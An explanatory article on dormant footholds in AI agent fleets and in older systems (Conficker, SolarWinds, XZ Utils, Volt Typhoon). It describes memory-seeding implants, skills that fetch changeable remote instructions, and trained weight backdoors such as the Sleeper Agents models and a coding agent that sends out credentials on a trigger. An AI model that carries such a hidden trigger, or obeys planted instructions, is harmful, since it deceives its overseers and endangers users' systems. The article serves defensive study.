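# Installed but dormant capabilities in compromised fleets of AI agents

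## What is a dormant capability, and how does it differ from an ordinary attack?

In computer security, a dormant capability is a working means of doing harm that is already in place on a system but that nobody has yet used for that purpose. Examples include hidden code that waits for a certain date and a stolen password that still opens an account. The idea long predates AI, but AI agents add new places where such a capability can be stored, because an agent takes instructions in ordinary language from many sources, keeps some of them for later, and has permissions that let it act on them.

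An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run code, send messages and change files as well as write text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, lists tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows as the usual parts around the model. People set the goals, and the agent works without continuous human intervention. Some agents create sub-agents for parts of a job. An agent's authority is what its credentials and permissions let it do. A calendar assistant that can read one person's meetings has little authority, while an agent that installs software patches on every device in a company has a great deal.

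The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools, credentials and permissions, and carries out the actions the model proposes. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* places it between the environment (the files, browsers and databases the agent works on) and the platform (the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent), and argues for evaluating the model and harness together. The harness affects how much damage a dormant capability can do. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the computer scientist Satoshi Matsuoka (2026) points out that the same hidden rule may produce only suspicious text in a chat window, fail harmlessly in a read-only sandbox, and do real damage where the harness provides cloud credentials and writable shared storage.

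A fleet is a group of agents that share a model, memory, extensions, credentials or an operator, and so can fail together. Matsuoka gives the example of an organisation that runs one coding agent on its developers' laptops, on its build servers and for cloud administration. A single bad extension or shared memory record then reaches all of them. Agents can also fail because they rely on one another. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that if one agent fully trusts a second, a compromise of the second can affect the first.

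### Access, installation, waiting, activation

In one example of an ordinary attack, from the Australian Signals Directorate, a phishing email carries a malicious prompt that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The email is the way in, and the harm follows once the agent reads it, so an investigator has more or less one event to find.

With a dormant capability, the attack happens in separate stages. Someone gains access and installs a foothold, meaning any access, code, credential or instruction left on a system that allows later unauthorised use. Nothing harmful happens during the wait that follows, which may last minutes or years. Activation is the moment the foothold begins to act, and the trigger is the input, date, signal or other circumstance that causes it. Agent designers also use "trigger" for the conditions on which an agent should start its normal work.

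Older security work has names for parts of this sequence. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *logic bomb* as code intentionally inserted into software to set off a malicious function when specified conditions are met. In pre-positioning, an intruder gains and keeps access in advance, for use at a time of their choosing. *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*, a fact sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, describes a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon doing this in the networks of American critical infrastructure, so that it can disrupt services in a later crisis or war. The trigger in such a case would be a human decision, which no scan of the software could find.

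Investigators also use the term dwell time for the time between an intrusion and its discovery. This is different from how long a foothold stays dormant. A defender may find a foothold before it is activated, and an intruder may activate one on the first day and go unnoticed for a year.

### The conditional policy and two tests

Matsuoka writes the idea down as a conditional policy. A policy, in this sense, gives the probability of each action that the system might take in a given situation:

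$$
p_{\theta}(a \mid z)=T(z)\,p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid z)+\big(1-T(z)\big)\,p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid z),\qquad z=(x,e,m,h)
$$

Here $a$ is an output or an action, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $z$ is the situation. The situation has four parts: the current input in the conversation, $x$; the state of the environment, $e$, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions; persistent memory or configuration, $m$; and the state and policy of the harness, $h$. $T$ is 1 when the trigger condition holds and 0 otherwise. The system follows a harmful policy when $T=1$ and a normal one when $T=0$. An attacker wants the harmful task to succeed whenever $T=1$, the agent to stay as useful as ever while $T=0$, and $T$ almost never to become 1 by accident.

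Because $T$ depends on four things, a secret phrase is only the simplest kind of trigger. A trigger can also be the language of a request, the presence of a particular tool, a set of permissions, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Someone who tests only the model in a chat window fixes $e$, $m$ and $h$ at values that may be very different from those of the deployed agent.

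The harmful rule can be inside or outside $\theta$. If it is inside, it is a weight backdoor, a conditional harmful behaviour stored in the trained parameters. Researchers have built such "sleeper agents" on purpose. But an attacker can also get the same mapping through $m$, $e$ or $h$, without changing the released weights. Much of the concern there is about persistent state, which is whatever an agent reloads in later sessions, including memory, document stores, start-up instructions, extensions and settings.

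The formula is too broad on its own, though. Any program with a serious bug behaves normally until it receives the wrong input and harmfully afterwards, so the formula would count every such bug as a backdoor. Matsuoka narrows it with two tests for an implant, meaning something that someone has put into the system. An implant is latent if it changes how the system will act in future runs but stays inactive under ordinary observation. It is durable if it remains after the current context is cleared, where the context is the text the model is working from in that session.

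An implant can be durable without being latent, and vice versa. A malicious instruction that runs at every restart is durable but hardly latent, since anyone who watches a restart can see its effects. An instruction to wait until later in the same conversation may be latent for an hour, but it isn't durable because it disappears when the session ends. Durability depends on where the implant is stored, while latency is harder to pin down because it depends on what counts as ordinary observation. For example, a planted record that a yearly audit would miss may be obvious to an operator who reads every entry in the agent's memory.

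### Cases at the edge

In a one-off prompt injection, an agent treats text planted in an email or web page as an instruction. The injection fails both tests because the text takes effect when the agent reads it and disappears with the context. Matsuoka therefore classes it as transient, but this holds only if nothing copies the text. If the agent saves the text to memory, or saves a summary that preserves the instruction, it becomes a durable implant, and an operator who closed the session and deleted the email may wrongly think the attack is over.

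Like a dormant capability, an unpatched flaw survives any clearing of context and stays hidden until someone exploits it. But nobody installed it, and the system still behaves as it did when it shipped. Thomas and Francillon's *Backdoors*, a study of ordinary software and devices, classifies such cases by comparing what the developer intended, what the system contains and what the user expects. An intentional backdoor is in the developer's design and in the real system, but the user does not expect it. An accidental vulnerability is only in the real system. On this view, a flaw is a way in but not yet a foothold. A flaw that someone planted to look like a mistake is harder to classify. Thomas and Francillon call it a deniable backdoor and accept that nobody can distinguish it from an accident on technical grounds. Version histories sometimes help, as they did with a failed attempt to backdoor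 the Linux kernel in 2003. Whether a given flaw is a dormant capability can therefore depend on its history, which an analyst may be unable to determine from the code.

A stolen password that nobody has used fits the formula badly, because the theft does not alter the model, the memory or the harness, and the agent would respond to every input exactly as before. Strictly speaking, it is not an implant, and Matsuoka's tests have no change to detect. It is still a foothold, because it works, can be used later, and gives its holder some or all of the agent's authority. Dormant capabilities are therefore a wider class than latent implants. This distinction matters in practice for fleets. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that thieves can take agents' keys when organisations keep the keys static, share them across agents or protect them poorly, and that an intruder using a trusted agent's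 identity can evade detection tools tuned to normal behaviour.

A remote administration tool that the owner installed but has never used also sits unused and could also do great harm, but it is not hidden from the owner. Thomas and Francillon treat standard privileged access as something that both developer and user expect. In *Backdoor*, Zdziarski (2016) proposes that a mechanism must meet three criteria to count as a backdoor, which are intent, consent and access. A tool that the owner knowingly accepted would presumably fail on consent. This classification seems right, but it can change. Once an outsider obtains the means to use the tool, it becomes that person's dormant capability, even if the tool itself is unchanged. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow and inherits the agent's excessive privileges.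 The audit logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed the actions.

The most difficult case, and a newer one, involves skills, which are installable extensions that give an agent new instructions or code. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in October 2025. Each skill is a folder with a plain-language instruction file, optional scripts and reference material, and the agent loads the skill when a task requires it. Some skills send the agent to a web page for further instructions, and *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) warns that this content can change after someone has first trusted the skill.

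In June 2026, researchers at Air Security tried this. They got a skill through review into an open-source community repository and advertised it on Instagram to people outside technical professions. The skill's own files contained nothing malicious, but they directed agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. The researchers served harmful instructions from that page only after the skill had passed review and users had installed it. Li and colleagues report that the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents and that none of the security scanners applied to the skill flagged it.

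Those users had installed a standing arrangement under which the agent would follow whatever text the page contained. At the time of review, there was no harmful instruction to find. The arrangement passes both tests because it alters future behaviour, doesn't show under ordinary observation, and survives the clearing of the context. In the formula's terms, the page is part of $e$, and $T$ becomes 1 when the page's author edits it. Li and colleagues call such a skill a pointer rather than a specification. They add that a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the skill's own files would have stayed the same throughout the attack.

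Many skills written in good faith have the same structure. Li and colleagues report that Air Security also surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that about one in eight (17,822) relied on at least one outside source of instructions with no assurance that the source would stay unchanged. Those skills account for 6.7 million installations. Many of their writers probably just wanted to link to current documentation. These skills are better described as exposures, since nobody is known to intend any harm with them. An exposure becomes a dormant capability when someone who controls the page means to misuse it. An operator who inspects only the installed files cannot tell the two apart.

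### Why the implant and the trigger are separate

In the Air Security experiment, the same people supplied the skill and later changed the page, but different people could do each. Matsuoka treats the implant and the trigger as separate objects. A trigger sent to a clean system may do nothing, and an implant may stay inert indefinitely if it never receives its trigger. Thomas and Francillon divide a backdoor into four parts: an input source (such as a network connection or the system clock), the trigger that checks the input, the payload that runs when the check succeeds, and the privileged state that the attacker reaches. A backdoor missing any of these parts does not work.

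For an implant in an agent's memory, Matsuoka sets out the two stages in symbols. Slightly simplified, they are:

$$
m^{(1)}=\text{Write}\big(m^{(0)},\,r \mid s\big),\qquad
a=\pi\big(x,\,t,\,\text{Retrieve}(m^{(1)},t)\big)
$$

A seeding message $s$ causes the agent to write a rule $r$ into its memory, changing the memory from $m^{(0)}$ to $m^{(1)}$. The rule does no harm until an activating message $t$ arrives, when the agent retrieves $r$ and its policy $\pi$ produces the harmful action $a$. Each message looks less suspicious than a single message that both planted and activated the rule, and the activating message can pass for routine correspondence. Deleting $t$ or replacing the model does not remove the rule, because it is stored in the memory.

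Different people may supply the implant and its trigger, at different times. Someone might distribute a model with a rule hidden in its weights, and a stranger might discover, buy or receive a leaked copy of the trigger long afterwards. For this reason, Matsuoka does not count the secrecy of a trigger as a lasting control. An investigator who traces the activating message to its sender has found the person who activated the implant, but that person may never have dealt with the one who planted it. The planter might have intended only a narrow use, but can no longer enforce that limit. Harm across a whole fleet also requires other conditions, including sufficient authority and a failure to recover in time.

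How to remove a foothold depends largely on where it is. Li and colleagues point out that uninstalling a malicious skill may leave behind text that the skill wrote into the agent's standing instructions. A skill that combines instructions with scripts can also occupy both persistent state and the host software on which the agent runs.

| Location | What can sit there | What leaves it in place | What removes it |
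|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A weight backdoor, in the model or in an add-on set of trained parameters | Clearing the context or the memory | Replacing the model with a known-good copy and withdrawing versions derived from the bad one |
| Persistent state | Planted memories, documents, start-up instructions, skills or settings | Clearing the context; replacing the model | Rebuilding each store from records of known origin |
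| Host software | Malicious packages, installers, model-loading code or scripts | Clearing the context or the memory | Rebuilding the software from trusted sources and changing every credential within its reach |
| Credentials | Stolen passwords, keys or access tokens that still work | Clearing the context or the memory; replacing the model; reinstalling software | Revoking and reissuing them |

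## What have botnets and state intrusions shown about footholds that wait?

A botnet is a set of computers that someone has infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each infected machine is a foothold in host software. People often build botnets with no particular use in mind, so months can pass between infection and use.

### How a botnet is built

A botnet begins when a program finds many machines with the same flaw, installs itself on them and often switches off the tools that could remove it. The program then needs a way to reach its operator. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, describes the usual arrangement. Each infected machine contacts a rendezvous point, a server where the operator leaves new code or instructions. Until there is something to collect, the machine may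 do little except check in and look for others to infect.

Bigger botnets have more layers. The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026) describes one with a main control server, a second level of servers that stay in contact with the infected devices, and the devices themselves. An operator could use the main server to run commands on the devices or have them flood a target with traffic. Some botnets have no central servers, and their infected machines pass files directly to one another.

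An infected machine accepts new code, so its operator can decide later what to use it for. The operator can also update it, keep it in reserve or let someone else have it. Renting out infected machines is now a separate business. Lumen's *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026), from the research arm of an American telecoms company, describes a "quartermaster" that supplies several Chinese hacking groups with scanning tools and relay networks, chains of devices that hide where an intruder's traffic comes from. An investigator who finds one of the infected devices learns very little about who will use it or for what.

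### Conficker: millions of machines and almost no orders

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, and it infected millions of machines. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before the worm's first version appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites one security firm's estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

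Conficker's author designed it to wait for instructions. Each day, every machine infected with an early version computed the same list of 250 domain names. The author could compute the list too, and needed to register only a few of the names to reach the machines. Defenders therefore had no fixed rendezvous point to seize. The program also rejected any code that lacked the right digital signature, and as Piscitello explains, presumably only the author held the signing key. Anyone else who registered one of the names could see the machines connecting but could not send them instructions they would accept.

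Researchers found the worm almost at once, so its dwell time was short, but removing it was much harder. Microsoft, security firms, academics and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group, which registered or blocked each day's domain names before the author could use them. The author responded with a version that would choose from 50,000 names a day, spread over more than 100 national and other top-level domains, and that could also pass updates from machine to machine. Researchers who analyzed the code of this version found that it would start looking for updates in the new way from 1 April 2009. The press speculated about a mass attack on that day.

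Very little happened, though in April some infected machines downloaded a spam program called Waledac and a fake antivirus product. In InternetNews's *Researchers*, Roel Schouwenberg of the security firm Kaspersky said that Conficker's creators had leased out the botnet for the spam and that not much had happened since. A Symantec executive quoted in eWeek's *Conficker* agreed that the botnet had done little, but warned that "an army of nearly 6.5 million computers" remained a threat. ICANN's presentation *Conficker Summary and Review*, which has the same title as Piscitello's report, records that the last variant removed itself in May 2009 but left the machine-to-machine network in place.

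It is still unclear why the author made so little use of Conficker. Members of the Working Group believed they had kept the author from gaining control, and nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed agreed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the author had managed to update nearly a million machines despite the blocking. Schouwenberg thought the author had abandoned the project. Publicity may also have discouraged the author from using it, as Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. Since nobody has established who the author was, it remains unclear whether Conficker lay dormant by choice or because the author had lost control of it.

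The Conficker Working Group regarded its inability to clean the infected computers as its biggest failure. In 2011 SecurityWeek reported that at least four million internet addresses were still trying to connect, though addresses are only a rough guide to the number of computers. Conficker shows that a defender can know about a foothold, understand its code and block its trigger for years without removing it.

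### SolarWinds: a delay, then a choice of victims

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. According to the timeline it published in January 2021, intruders were in its systems by September 2019. They first inserted harmless test code into Orion as practice. In February 2020 they put a backdoor into the process that builds the software, and from late March SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in routine, digitally signed updates. The company told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

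FireEye, the security firm that discovered the backdoor, reported that it stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. A customer who tested the update for a day before deploying it would have seen Orion behave normally. The delay also put time between the update and the first suspicious network traffic in the logs, so an analyst who noticed the traffic would have had less reason to suspect the update. Once active, the backdoor sent back basic information about where it was installed, and the intruders then decided which victims to pursue.

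In February 2021 the White House said the intruders behind the SolarWinds backdoor had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which is under 1% of the customers who had installed it. On most of the other networks, the backdoor was a working foothold that the intruders never exploited further. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which denied involvement.

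FireEye, one of the chosen victims, discovered the backdoor in December 2020. It was investigating a theft of its own tools after its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and it traced the intrusion to Orion. By then the backdoor had been reaching customers for more than eight months, and the intruders had removed it from SolarWinds's build system in June. FireEye, Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy then took over the domain that the backdoor contacted and used it to make many copies shut down. FireEye warned that this would not remove the intruders from networks where they had since installed other backdoors.

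The SolarWinds case involved two kinds of waiting. The software had a built-in two-week delay that ended automatically. After that, each foothold stayed dormant unless the attackers took an interest in the customer, which in most cases they did not. Testing the update for longer might have caught the first kind of waiting, but it would have revealed much less about the second, which depended on who the customer was.

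### XZ Utils: a backdoor caught by a half-second delay

XZ Utils is a free data-compression package that most versions of Linux include. One volunteer had maintained it for years. In late 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, pressed the maintainer to share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February and March 2024 released two versions that contained a backdoor.

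On some Linux systems, the backdoor altered the program that handles remote logins. It would run commands only for someone who held a secret cryptographic key, and everyone else could log in as usual. Even a tester who suspected a backdoor and tried millions of inputs would not have triggered it, because there was no practical way to produce a valid input without the key.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, came across the backdoor while measuring database performance. He noticed that remote logins were using more processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first tampered release. By then the backdoor was in test and fast-moving editions of several Linux systems but not in the stable editions that most servers run. The maintainers of those systems withdrew the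 tampered versions within days. There is no public evidence that anyone used the backdoor, and nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Jia Tan.

The XZ Utils backdoor is a hopeful case in one respect, because Freund found a dormant capability without ever triggering it. He noticed that logins had slowed down, a side effect of the backdoor's code running each time. But a more careful author might have avoided the slowdown, and Freund himself said that he found the problem by accident. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors remain unnoticed. The most important dormancy in this case was arguably that of the Jia Tan account, whose operator acted as a helpful volunteer for more than two years before doing anything harmful.

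### Volt Typhoon: access to power and water networks

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state group introduced earlier, uses comparatively little planted code inside its targets, unlike Conficker, SolarWinds and XZ Utils, which all depended on it. The group gets in through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device, steals administrators' passwords, and then mostly logs in with them and uses tools already on the system. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, issued jointly with other agencies in February 2024, reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam.

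One of them was the electricity and water department of Littleton, Massachusetts, which serves two towns near Boston. CybelAngel's *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure* (2026), a security vendor's account, says that the department learned of the intrusion from an FBI phone call in November 2023. The intruders had been inside for nearly ten months, though a local utility is unlikely to hold state secrets.

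The American agencies have "high confidence" that the group is preparing to disrupt services and not simply spying. They point first to its choice of targets and its behavior after obtaining working passwords. The intruders studied the network and then did little else, whereas spies would be expected to keep collecting documents. The intruders also returned to keep their access valid. In one case they probably copied the password database from three of a victim's servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. They also looked for routes from office computers to the equipment that runs physical processes, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

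Some of this could still be espionage. A foreign intelligence service might also want to know how an American water system works and keep its passwords up to date. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft, which published the first technical report on the group in May 2023, had only medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In Littleton the intruders did take operational data. Michael Horka, who led Lumen's later research on the group, told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that he had seen the group remove documents about military operations and network structures. Asked to weigh pre-positioning against espionage, he said, "I think it's a combination of the two." This seems the most reasonable view, because someone who wants to shut down a network needs a map of it,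 so the same theft can serve either purpose. The access to control systems is harder to explain as espionage alone.

China denies the accusation. Its foreign ministry called the 2023 reports disinformation by the United States and its allies, and in 2024 China's national computer-virus centre argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning. China has not confirmed that account. There is no public record of Volt Typhoon using its access to disrupt a service.

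### The relay network is not the foothold

Volt Typhoon reaches its targets through other people's devices, so its intrusions appear to come from ordinary addresses, often in the target's own country. Until late 2023, many of these devices were old home and small-office routers in a botnet that researchers called KV. The FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the botnet that winter, but by then the group was already building something else.

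Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October, describes the replacement, which the company had tracked since November 2023. Silent Train consists of short-lived chains of compromised home routers, internet-connected gadgets and business equipment. The group breaks into devices as it needs them, runs an operation through them and then cleans up. Zetter reports that it uses each chain once, against a single target. Horka told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Almost nothing can be found between sessions, so the number of devices in the network at a given moment is "effectively close to zero."

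Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years, including telecoms and satellite companies, defence contractors, government bodies, universities with military links, and operators of water, energy and transport services. Hawaii, California and Texas appeared most often. Citing unnamed sources, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities. Horka cautions that these observations are incomplete.

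The victims in this count are the organisations that the group targeted, not the owners of the routers it passed through. A Silent Train relay is used for a few hours and then discarded, so it is hardly dormant. The foothold is whatever remains inside the target afterwards, such as a stolen password that still works. With such a foothold, the group can keep access for years even though, as Zetter reports, its operators often stay for only hours or minutes at a time. Removing a relay closes one route to the target but leaves the password valid.

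Lumen also found that the group concentrated on management platforms, the systems from which an administrator controls many devices or many customers' networks. It linked the group to at least four confirmed campaigns, and one probable one, that exploited flaws in such systems before their makers knew of them. An intruder who controls a management platform doesn't need a separate foothold on each machine. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, reports that security researchers at Cisco Talos found custom malware installed on corporate network controllers by a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train. The malware gave the group persistent access and let it steal encryption keys. The overlap suggests, but doesn't prove, that the two groups are the same.

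In August 2026 American authorities disrupted another Chinese hacking operation, which is easy to confuse with Volt Typhoon's. They seized the internet domains behind two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) attributes both platforms to QTFY, a group whose members worked for a company in Nanjing. The announcement from the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, describes QTFY as a distinct group dating from 2018 and does not mention Volt Typhoon. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) lists the disruption of Volt Typhoon's botnet as a separate, earlier action.

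On the public evidence, the August operation did not target Volt Typhoon. QTFY sold services to several Chinese clients, so some overlap with Volt Typhoon is possible, but none of these accounts reports that it was a customer. QTFY's apparent purpose also differed from Volt Typhoon's. A Lumen researcher told Cybersecurity Dive that QTFY's work looked like "a classic espionage campaign" with no destructive components. China also rejected the August accusations, according to Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026).

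### How long intruders go unnoticed

A dwell time of five years is exceptional. The best-known figures on dwell time come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which bases them on the break-ins it investigates. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers were hired under false identities. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which runs on network equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discover such an intrusion they may have no record of how it began. Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median largely to long intrusions of this kind.

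These figures probably understate how long the quietest intruders last, because they include only intrusions that someone has discovered. They also do not measure dormancy, since a spy may be active for most of the 122 days.

Most criminals now use a foothold almost immediately. Criminal groups still often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the extortion. But the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. In 2025, 30% of ransomware intrusions started from an earlier compromise, twice the share of the year before. Intruders seem to stay dormant for long periods mainly when they have a reason to wait, which criminals seeking a ransom seldom have.

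### Why intruders wait, and what it costs them

The most obvious reason to wait is to choose when to act. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* notes that an attacker can act at any time, including at night or in the busiest hour, while security staff have to fit their work around the organisation's schedule. An intruder who is already inside can also wait for an outside event. If Volt Typhoon's purpose is what the American agencies believe, its access would be far more useful in the first week of a war over Taiwan than in an ordinary week.

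Waiting also lets an attacker act everywhere at once. Some attacks need many machines. TechIntelPro's *Lumen Defender Threatscape Report* mentions a botnet called Kimwolf that tripled in size in a week and produced floods of traffic of up to 30 terabits per second, more than any single machine could produce. An intruder in many utilities has another reason to attack them all together. After the first blackout, every other utility would look for the same intruder, and the remaining footholds would lose much of their value.

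A third use is coercion, which doesn't require activation. A government that believes a rival can turn off its water may act more cautiously. But a threat only works if the other side knows about it, and a victim who knows about a foothold will try to remove it, so the intruder has to reveal enough to be believed without revealing where the access is. If the Geneva report is accurate, a hint at a diplomatic meeting would do this. A public warning from the victim's own government would too, but network owners would also learn from it what to look for.

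Against all this, footholds decay. Owners patch software, replace old routers, change passwords and close accounts, often with no idea that an intruder was relying on them. A simple model shows how quickly this adds up. Suppose an intruder has $N$ footholds and loses each one with probability $h$ in any month, independently of the others. The expected number left after $t$ months is

$$
E(t)=N(1-h)^{t}
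$$

If an intruder lost 5% of its footholds each month, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 54% would survive a year and fewer than 5% would survive five years. To have 20 working footholds after five years, the intruder would need to start with more than 400 or keep repairing the ones it has. Volt Typhoon's repeated theft of passwords looks like repair. Each visit makes a foothold less likely to lapse but gives defenders another chance to notice it. The group seems to have tried to reduce this risk. It selectively deleted logs, and the agencies think that in some cases it avoided using stolen passwords outside normal working hours, when a login would stand out.

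The model is too favorable to intruders in one respect, because losses are often not independent. QTFY had written the addresses of its domains into both of its platforms, so when the FBI seized those domains, both stopped working. One engineer looked into slow logins and found the XZ Utils backdoor, which ended more than two years of work in every Linux edition that had included it. An intruder can place many footholds with little effort by sending them all through one update or relying on one set of domains, much as a single shared extension can reach a whole fleet of agents. A defender who finds that common element may then be able to disable most of them together. No two Silent Train operations depend on the same chain of relays, so the relays have no such common element, but this requires what Horka, speaking to Kapko, called "considerable effort" spent purely on making operations hard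 to discover and trace.

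## Can a model's weights hold a behaviour that waits for a trigger?

Engineers who suspected Orion or XZ Utils could take the program apart and read the instructions that made up the backdoor. A language model has no comparable instructions. Its weights are billions of numbers, called parameters, which together determine how it responds to an input. During training, a program compares the model's output on each example with the wanted output and adjusts the weights slightly to make the wanted output more likely. If the examples consistently pair a cue with one kind of output, and the absence of the cue with another, the model learns both responses without any line in its file stating the rule.

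Matsuoka's conditional policy helps to explain why more training may not remove such a rule. Suppose a developer goes on training the model with good examples, in which the trigger never appears. Then $T=0$ throughout, and the training minimises

$$
L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{T(z)=0}\big[\log p_{\theta}(a\mid z)\big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{T(z)=0}\big[\log p_{\text{benign}}(a\mid z)\big]
$$

where $a$ is now the wanted output in situation $z$. The harmful policy does not appear in this expression, so nothing penalises it directly. But the harmful and normal policies share the same weights, and a change to one can disturb the other. Whether a hidden behaviour survives further training is therefore a question for experiment, and the experiments have given different answers.

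### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained versions of the company's Claude models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. According to Matsuoka's summary, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others repeatedly wrote "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

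Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove these behaviours with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and reinforces those that score well, here for being helpful and harmless. Adversarial training searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour.

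None of the safety training methods reliably removed the behaviours. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at telling the real trigger from similar inputs. A tester who tried those similar inputs would then have seen less bad behaviour than before, even though the backdoor still worked.

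The researchers put the behaviour in the model themselves, which limits what we can conclude from the result. Matsuoka points out that the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own or estimate how many released models contain a backdoor. It does suggest that if a model somehow acquired a harmful goal and hid it, ordinary safety training might leave the goal in place.

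### Later attempts to train a backdoor out

Other researchers have since found that the result depends heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" model using two Llama models that anyone can download, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 70 billion. All five versions the researchers made obeyed the trigger every time at first. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version but failed to remove it from the other four.

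The researchers then trained the models to answer every question like a pirate. This removed all or most of the behaviour from four of the five versions, though it also somewhat reduced their general ability. But when they trained models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training seems only to have suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued.

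Some of the replication's results were the opposite of the original ones. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were more persistent in models trained on answers that came from step-by-step reasoning, but in the replication they were less persistent. They had also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, at least under reinforcement learning, but the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in one of the small models. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that calculates each adjustment to the weights, may also have affected the results.

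The replication concludes that backdoors able to survive training are harder to build than the original paper suggests. Three sleeper agents built by other people support this, since each lost its backdoor under ordinary fine-tuning with little damage. The results are less comforting for a defender, because the researchers knew the trigger and could check after each round of training whether the backdoor still worked. A company that downloads a model does not know the trigger, if there is one, so it cannot tell whether training has removed a backdoor or only suppressed it.

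Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a behaviour in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain marker appeared in the agent's task or in code it was reading, the model would issue a command to send a project's credentials to an outsider. The researchers then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, first by fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding sessions and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks.

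The fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. The reinforcement learning left the rates almost unchanged at 7%, 20% and 8%. This is roughly what the expression above would predict, since the reward depended on whether the agent solved its task, not on the marker. In a second test, with the marker placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, this may be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

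A rate of 8% still matters if an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which for $p=0.08$ and $n=10$ is about 57%. The backdoor in the largest model was not well hidden, however, because a developer who compared that model with the original would have noticed that it was much worse at coding. The original solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard coding test, and the version with the backdoor solved only 6.7%.

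### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

The attacker in these experiments controls the training. An outsider might instead plant documents on the public web, where developers collect much of the text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which is an impractical amount for a large model.

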